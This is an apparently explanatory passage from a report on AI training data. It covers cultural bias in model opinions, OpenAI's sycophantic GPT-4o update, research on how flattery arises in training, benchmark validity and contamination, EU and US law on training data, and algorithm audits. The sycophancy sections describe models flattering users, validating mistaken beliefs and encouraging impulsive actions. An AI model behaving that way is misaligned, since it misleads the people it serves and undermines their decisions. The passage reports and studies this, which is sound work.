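The team also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans, the US sample as a whole fared no worse than with a representative group, but non-white participants fared worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared with three others, so any single reward score will fit many people badly.

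All of PRISM's participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. PRISM can't show what people who use a model only in Hindi or Arabic would prefer.

### Comparing a model's opinions with people's

Researchers can also ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with people's answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of five GPT models, whose answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

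*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared answers from ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. It scored agreement from 0 to 1. On average, the models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a difference of 0.09, or a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. The models also agreed more with people who were richer, more educated or less religious. Giving every country the same mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

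A model can raise its agreement score by avoiding strong opinions. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chooses the middle scores 0.76, and one that always chooses an end scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score of the ten models, 0.745, and it tended to choose the middle. The score is therefore better for comparing groups of people than for ranking models. Wightman and colleagues also had to drop eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most were about controversial topics or particular institutions, and the gaps may be largest on these eight questions.

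All those questions were in English. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. The table shows how much each change of wording narrowed the gap between the models' answers and those of the matching human respondents. The gap started between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a minus sign means that it grew.

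| Change | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Also state the user's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Ask how a person from that country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing the language altered the answers but seldom moved them closer to the opinions of the people who speak it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) similarly found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the request, and that no language has a fixed lean. The last row shows that the models had some information about how opinions differ between countries but didn't use it by default. Adding more text from those countries might therefore do little to change a model's own stated opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should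 adopt the majority view of a user's country.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

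OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

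Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version of GPT-4o to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and product use. Approval was therefore part of both the training and the test, just as the imaginary hospital trained and tested its model on the same incomplete admission records. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can approve of bad advice seconds after reading it but may take weeks to discover the problem.

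OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

If human ratings teach models to flatter users, we would expect raters to prefer answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three rating datasets, using an AI model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. In an earlier check on 299 examples, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time.

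| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The datasets differed most when users were wrong. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, raters favored agreeable answers by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and less agreeable ones by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Recruiting a wider range of raters may reduce the preference for agreeing with mistaken users, but the datasets also differ in their requests and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

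Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models with released copies from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest later increases came in a stage that rewards answers a program can check, when the rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

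These results are evidence against the idea that ratings are the main cause of flattery in every model. But they don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs signal as a cause, because the three models learned from fixed sets of answer pairs rather than from product users' reactions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation, cites work showing that whether ratings increase or reduce flattery depends on the bias in the comparisons. Approval can also affect training before the rating stage, because existing models write some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. If those models flatter, the new one will learn to imitate them.

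Developers increasingly use AI models as raters too, and the instructions given to these raters can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model with rules that rewarded each of 20 values or its opposite. Copies trained to favor a value wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favor its opposite. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause flattery, and 20 random values had mixed effects.

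Both training studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. König and colleagues point out that small experiments alone can't establish whether a result holds at a larger scale.

### Approval against accuracy

A model can also become more agreeable after training. In the same Meta study, placing a short profile of the user just before a request raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.3 points. The profiles and requests were artificial, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such profiles, not how often they mislead real users.

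Instructions that make a model more accurate can also lower its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions, they rated this one as less respectful and less satisfying. A developer who chose the version with the best ratings would have rejected it.

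Users didn't rate the deliberately flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so they seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra praise. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. In a second experiment, people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

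Reducing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that counted only agreement would score those responses as an improvement. Developers therefore need test cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

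### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics problems, and a model gets a point when its final answer matches the answer key. People often cite the score as a measure of the construct of mathematical reasoning.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks released by companies.

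16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%, so a lead of one or two points over another model may be due to chance.

The choice of questions can limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Scoring rules cause other errors. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, which a model can get wrong even when it has solved the problem.

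The answer key may be wrong too, as Northcutt and colleagues found in the older test datasets described above. Such errors matter most when models score close to 100%. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A model that scored 97% must have matched at least 20 of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because its training text included the benchmark.

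Training on test questions, known as contamination, can raise a model's score without improving its ability. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals. Keeping some questions secret makes contamination easier to detect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends testing convergent validity, for example by checking whether models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on others.

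Contamination also complicates claims about progress. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better designs may explain this, but König and colleagues argue that training data have also come to resemble benchmark tasks more closely over the same years. In one study they discuss, researchers gave older and newer models the same extra training on material related to the test, and concluded that such training was an important cause of the apparent gains in efficiency. König and colleagues caution that this comparison measures how well a model adapts to a test, not what it could do beforehand.

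Testing a model on every benchmark question can be expensive, so some researchers estimate its score from a small subset. König and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates fail for the best-performing models, so a developer who relied on them could overlook the best one.

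## What the law requires of training data and prediction targets

Hardly any law mentions labels or target variables by name. How far a law controls them usually depends on how judges and regulators interpret words like "relevant", "accurate" and "job related". The European Union and the United States have been diverging in their approaches.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed rules for a list of high-risk uses. These include screening job applicants, grading students, scoring credit, deciding who gets public benefits or public health services, and assessing the risk that someone will offend.

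### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, sets four standards, which depend on the system's intended purpose.

| Standard | What it could mean at the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|
| Relevant | The records help to show which patients will need care |
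| Sufficiently representative | The model can learn enough about rural patients, dialysis patients and other groups |
| Free of errors, to the best extent possible | Few admissions are missing or miscoded |
| Complete, to the best extent possible | The files include stays at other hospitals |

None of these standards has a numerical threshold. "Sufficiently representative" could mean that the data match the population's proportions or that they include enough cases from each group. The article also requires suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, which suggests the second meaning. Developers can combine data sets to meet the standards, so the hospital could add dialysis records from neighboring hospitals.

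The Act's binding text is less demanding than the Commission's plain-language summary, under which data must be "free of errors". Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, applies the standards to labels as well as features.

Article 10 also requires developers to track where their data came from, why it was first collected, how it was labeled and cleaned, and what gaps remain. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the feedback loops of predictive policing.

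Article 10 comes closest to regulating the choice of target where it requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The hospital's analysts would have to write down that they are using emergency admissions as a measure of need. A regulator could then ask why, and what happens to patients who never reach a hospital. But Article 10 doesn't set a standard for how good a proxy has to be, or require developers to compare it with a better measure.

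Whether training data are relevant also depends heavily on how the developer describes the system. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the developer intends, including what its instructions and sales materials say. Cost records are plainly relevant to a score sold as a forecast of cost, but they are much harder to defend if the company markets the score as a way to find the sickest patients.

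### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An auditor who wants to compare error rates by race needs to know people's race, and EU data protection law forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies. The restricted categories also include religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this exception as a case where non-discrimination law and data protection law conflict.

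In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. In the signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers explain that bias can also come from how an organization uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as software that scores permit applications, can restrict people's rights too.

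Processing must still be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate. The organization must record why, keep the data secure, give no other party access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The ban on access could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and deletion could prevent anyone from repeating the test later.

Article 4a doesn't require anyone not covered by the high-risk rules to look for bias. It also doesn't help when nobody has collected the data needed to test for it. Britain's benefits department, which EU law doesn't cover, couldn't test its model for racial bias because too few people had answered the optional question about race.

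### The delay until December 2027

Article 10's duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) voted on June 16 to postpone them. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed on June 29. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

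The main argument for waiting is that developers didn't have the technical standards they needed. A developer that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement, so standards could settle what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. A joint committee of the European standards bodies has been drafting standards on data set quality and managing bias. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, goes through the Article 10 wording that the committee has to turn into technical requirements. The July 2026 amendment still describes the standards as delayed, and adds that several countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

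But the delay makes people affected by high-risk systems wait another 16 months for protection. It can also have effects after 2027, because a hiring tool that goes on sale before the rules apply can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The delay gives companies more time to bring such tools to market.

A company may reasonably wait to learn how many cases from each group a regulator expects. But it can write down what its label is supposed to measure, and check a few hundred records against their sources, without waiting for a technical standard.

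### Predictions that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI however accurate the predictions are. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains, and the Commission has published guidelines on them that aren't binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. Four of the bans concern what a model may infer or predict about a person:

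- **Social scoring.** Nobody may score people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may predict that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality.
- **Emotions.** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons.
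- **Sensitive traits.** Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

*Prohibited AI Practices*, a 2025 study of these rules, notes that the Commission's first proposal had no bans on individual crime prediction, emotion recognition or biometric categorization, and that these bans entered the Act later.

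The bans are narrower than they sound. The one on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits, and it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A courtroom tool that uses a defendant's criminal record and leaves the decision to a judge would more likely fall under the high-risk rules. The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, like PredPol's, because they aren't predictions about a person.

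The ban on inferring emotions doesn't mention personality. Retorio's software, whose personality scores changed when an applicant put on glasses, would probably fall under the rules for hiring tools instead. The ban on inferring sensitive traits leaves out sex and age, so it doesn't cover a program that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It also exempts the labeling of lawfully acquired image collections, so an auditor can check whether a face data set contains enough people with dark skin.

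A system that Article 5 permits may still be illegal under other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The most important of these is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Accuracy in data protection law

Under the GDPR, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organization has to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and people can demand a correction. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the data to train a model. They cover many label errors, such as an admission entered under the wrong patient's name.

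Accuracy requirements don't test whether a sample is representative. Every entry in a hospital's files could be accurate even if the files contained no rural patients.

It is less clear whether the accuracy principle covers label bias. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because an exam is meant to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, "no admission" is accurate as a billing record. A patient could argue that it becomes inaccurate when the hospital uses it as a measure of need. But the entry is still true, and the more natural complaint is that the hospital drew a bad inference from it.

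A risk score is also personal data, but it's an estimate. If a patient with a 20% risk of admission is later admitted, that doesn't show the score was wrong. Britain's data protection regulator advises organizations to label such scores as statistically informed guesses so that people don't mistake them for facts.

The United States has no general equivalent, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile credit reports and background checks to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible.

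### Disparate impact and the 1978 Guidelines

Under American employment law, a job requirement can be illegal because of its effects, a form of liability called "disparate impact". In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled them illegal under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, even though lower courts had found no intention to discriminate.

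Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how a case proceeds.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
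3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to carry out the first two steps. As a rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it's below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The recruiters in the earlier example hired women at half the rate of men, so the employer would have to show that its selection method was valid.

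The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related validity means scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. Content validity means the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job. A model trained on past records would normally need evidence of criterion-related validity, for which the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation.

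### Whether an accurate prediction of a proxy is enough

Under the Guidelines, accurately predicting a proxy is evidence of validity only if the proxy itself matters to the job. A model that perfectly copied those recruiters' decisions would not meet this standard, because the decisions don't measure anyone's work.

The Guidelines let an employer use some other proxies, such as length of service, absences or error rates, without a full analysis of the job if it can show that they are important to the business. An employer with high training costs could therefore justify predicting who will stay. But the Guidelines also tell employers to examine these measures for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores, so harassment that drives women out should count against using length of service as a label.

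The Supreme Court examined both the sample and the labels in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper company had validated its tests against supervisors' rankings of their workers. The Court objected that nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied, and that the study covered experienced, white workers while the company gave the tests to job applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white. The Court was more lenient a year later in *Washington v. Davis*, when it accepted a test for police recruits because scores were related to performance in the training course, without evidence that test scores or training performance predicted good police work.

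Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that the central question for machine learning under Title VII is whether the target variable is job related. If it is, a model that predicts the target well will usually survive a legal challenge. The Guidelines were written for paper tests, but they address a form of selective labels. An employer has performance records only for the people it hired, whose scores cover a narrower range than all applicants' scores, and it has to report any statistical correction for the narrower range.

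### The federal retreat since 2025

An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. Those regulations had covered many police forces and courts. The Constitution doesn't provide the same protection, because it forbids only intentional discrimination by government.

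The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which followed on June 9, 2026, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job related. On this reading, almost any proxy with a plausible link to the job would pass, even if the employer had not studied its validity.

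Federal agencies have started to act on the opinion:

- The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.
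- The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

The opinion doesn't change the statute, and courts are free to disagree with the department. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, under Title VII or state law.

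One such private case concerns Workday, whose software screens job applications for many large employers. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, claims the software disadvantages people over 40. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The June opinion explicitly does not address age discrimination.

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents argue that a race-neutral admissions policy is meant to reduce the number of Asian American students. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that the lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students weren't underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group has to show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. According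 to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the ruling could affect employment law. If the parents win, an employer that adjusts a model to raise one group's share might face a claim even when no group ends up underrepresented.

### State laws and health care

Some states, by contrast, have added rules on AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. New York City requires audits of hiring tools; the next section discusses this requirement. A December 2025 executive order directed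 the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, it required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

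This duty focuses on features, so a hospital could easily have met it and still missed the fault in the health-cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The hospital would have had to examine the score because it used age and sex, but the developer had left race out, and the racial bias came from the prediction target. The general prohibition would still have applied, though only after someone noticed the problem.

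### Which laws test the data and which test the target

| Law | Test of the data | Test of the target |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (from December 2027) | Representativeness, errors, gaps and bias | Developers must state what the data are meant to measure |
| AI Act, Article 5 | None | Forbids some predictions outright |
| GDPR accuracy principle | Errors about individuals | Uncertain |
| Uniform Guidelines | Whether the people studied resemble the applicants | Must represent important work behavior or results |
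| Title VII, as the Justice Department now reads it | None | A plausible link to a valid business purpose |
| Section 1557 rule | Inputs that measure protected attributes | None specifically |
| Title VI and the Constitution, for courts and police | None without evidence of intent | None without evidence of intent |

The Uniform Guidelines test the target most directly, and the federal government is now trying to withdraw them.

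### Arguments over the American changes

The strongest argument for the changes is that disparate-impact rules push employers to treat people differently by race. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better, and the city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that wants to avoid liability will watch its racial totals. It also considers the validation requirements too complicated and expensive for ordinary companies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a Justice Department statement that the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance".

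However, employers use validation studies to find out whether a test predicts performance. One interview program gave a 73% match to a reporter who was reading German. An employer that used it would not be hiring on performance, whatever its effect on different races. The cost of a study is a better reason to simplify the Guidelines than to presume that every test works.

The office's reading of the 1991 law also faces legal objections. Congress stated that it meant to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989, when the Court loosened it, but the office treats the law as mainly changing who has to prove a business justification. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. A company that stops validating its tests could lose a private lawsuit that it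 would otherwise have won.

A test based on intent is also poorly suited to the faults auditors find in training data, because a model can learn to produce biased results from billing records or supervisors' ratings without anyone intending it. The office would still allow statistics as evidence of intent, but an employer could rebut them with any reasonable business explanation.

The opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that reweighted its training cases by race, as Amsterdam did by nationality, would be taking a serious risk. Replacing a poor label with a better measure of job performance is much easier to defend, because the employer would have a reason to do it even if every applicant were of the same race.

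The choice of target also affects the third step of a disparate-impact case, where the worker has to offer an equally effective alternative. In the health-cost study, the model trained to predict illness was worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is equally effective depends on the goal. In an employment case with the same pattern, the result would depend on which goal the court accepted, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants employers to have wide latitude to define that goal.

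## How an audit is carried out and what audits have missed

Laws that require audits tend to leave the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software don't specify how auditors get access to a system, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. The order of steps also matters, because an auditor who starts testing before anyone has named the intended outcome will probably just compare the model's predictions with the label it was trained to predict.

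### The order of the work

At the imaginary hospital, the auditor starts with the decision about who gets the 1,500 places and asks the managers to write down what they want to know about each patient. The auditor can check their answer against the program's budget and founding documents. If some managers want to find the sickest patients and others want to reduce admissions, the auditor should report that disagreement first, since a label that suits one aim may not suit the other.

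The auditor next reviews documents on the origin of the data and the choice of target. The auditor needs to know why the hospital first collected the records, who entered the labels, which patients the analysts dropped, and which other targets they considered. Often no such record exists. The target may still be a good one, but nobody can show that anyone compared it with an alternative, so the auditor has to do the comparison from scratch. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a review of governance and risks as a precondition for meaningful statistics.

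The auditor then asks for data and scores. The hospital may refuse in order to protect patients' privacy, so a refusal doesn't prove a fault, but the auditor can't count an unanswered question as a pass. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence decline to give an opinion and explain why, and model auditors can do the same for any of the four audit questions they can't answer.

The auditor compares the training sample with the population, re-checks a random sample of labels, counts the cases without outcomes, and compares the model's scores with an independent measure of need. A falsification test can show whether the scores predict something they shouldn't. It's best to fix the measures and sample sizes before testing. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most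 flattering results.

Interviews can provide information that is missing from the files. A clerk may know that a blank means "not asked", and a nurse may admit that nobody looks at the list of scores. The auditor needs to talk to the people who enter the data and use the scores, as well as the developers. If managers allow interviews only with the developers, the auditor lacks first-hand accounts of how staff use the scores.

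The report gives the evidence and the margin of error for each answer, and lists what the auditor couldn't check. After the hospital has made its changes, the auditor repeats the same tests. If the hospital has deleted the old model, data or report, nobody can tell whether anything improved.

### What each level of access can answer

An auditor with access only to outputs can submit cases and see the results, or review counts of who was selected. At the next level of access, the auditor gets each person's score, group and recorded outcome. Full access adds the training data and the code.

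| Audit question | Outputs only | Scores with outcomes | Full data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sample match the population? | No | Partly, through error rates for each group | Yes, with a reference source for the population |
| Are the records right? | No | Only with source documents | Only with source documents, though the code shows how analysts cleaned the data |
| Whose outcomes did anyone record? | No | Shows which scored cases lack an outcome | Also shows which cases the analysts dropped |
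| Is the label a fair stand-in? | No | Yes, with an independent measure of the intended outcome | Shows how analysts built the label, but still requires the independent measure |

Outputs alone can expose a bad tool, as they did when the journalist read German to interview software. But even full access to the developer's files doesn't answer the second and fourth questions, because the evidence for them lies elsewhere. Researchers found the fault in the health-cost score by comparing scores with medical records. In Rotterdam, journalists had the welfare model's code and training data but lacked the recorded outcomes.

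An auditor doesn't always need a copy of the model. Gerchick and colleagues describe a proposal by Stephen Casper and others in which a company would let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's parameters.

### Dataset documentation

A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's creators answer in writing. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it, modeled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A related document, the model card, describes a finished model's intended uses and its performance for different groups.

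The answers help an auditor decide where to look. The section on collection may show who is missing, and the section on labeling may show that one clerk coded every record. But the dataset's creators write the datasheet, so the auditor still has to check it. Even an accurate datasheet can miss the main problem. A datasheet for the hospital's files could describe every column correctly without mentioning that managers would later treat admissions as a measure of need.

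Dataset creators often leave parts of their descriptions blank. In 2024, Yang, Liang and Zou studied 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even among the popular ones, only about 2% of the text dealt with considerations for using the data, where an auditor would look for warnings about bias and limitations. The researchers did not check whether the text was true.

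### What public auditors ask and have found

National audit offices usually have a legal right to see a government agency's files, which few private auditors have. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a framework for AI in 2021. The framework groups questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests audit procedures for each. The data questions cover where the data came from, how reliable they are and why developers chose particular variables. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have jointly published guidance that covers machine learning projects from management and data through to everyday use.

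The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced an audit framework that includes ethics. The court applied it to nine government algorithms, from one that sends traffic fines to the right address to others that partly automate decisions. Six failed to meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court had chosen the nine through a risk analysis (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so the failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms. The court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

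Auditors can't examine systems they don't know about. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that only 5% were in the official register and about half had no proper risk assessment.

New York has similar gaps. The State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that none of the state agencies examined had regularly audited their AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. The Department of Motor Vehicles had its own AI policy but exempted its facial recognition system from review. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up audit found New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 and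 still had no complete inventory of its AI systems. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had it independently audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

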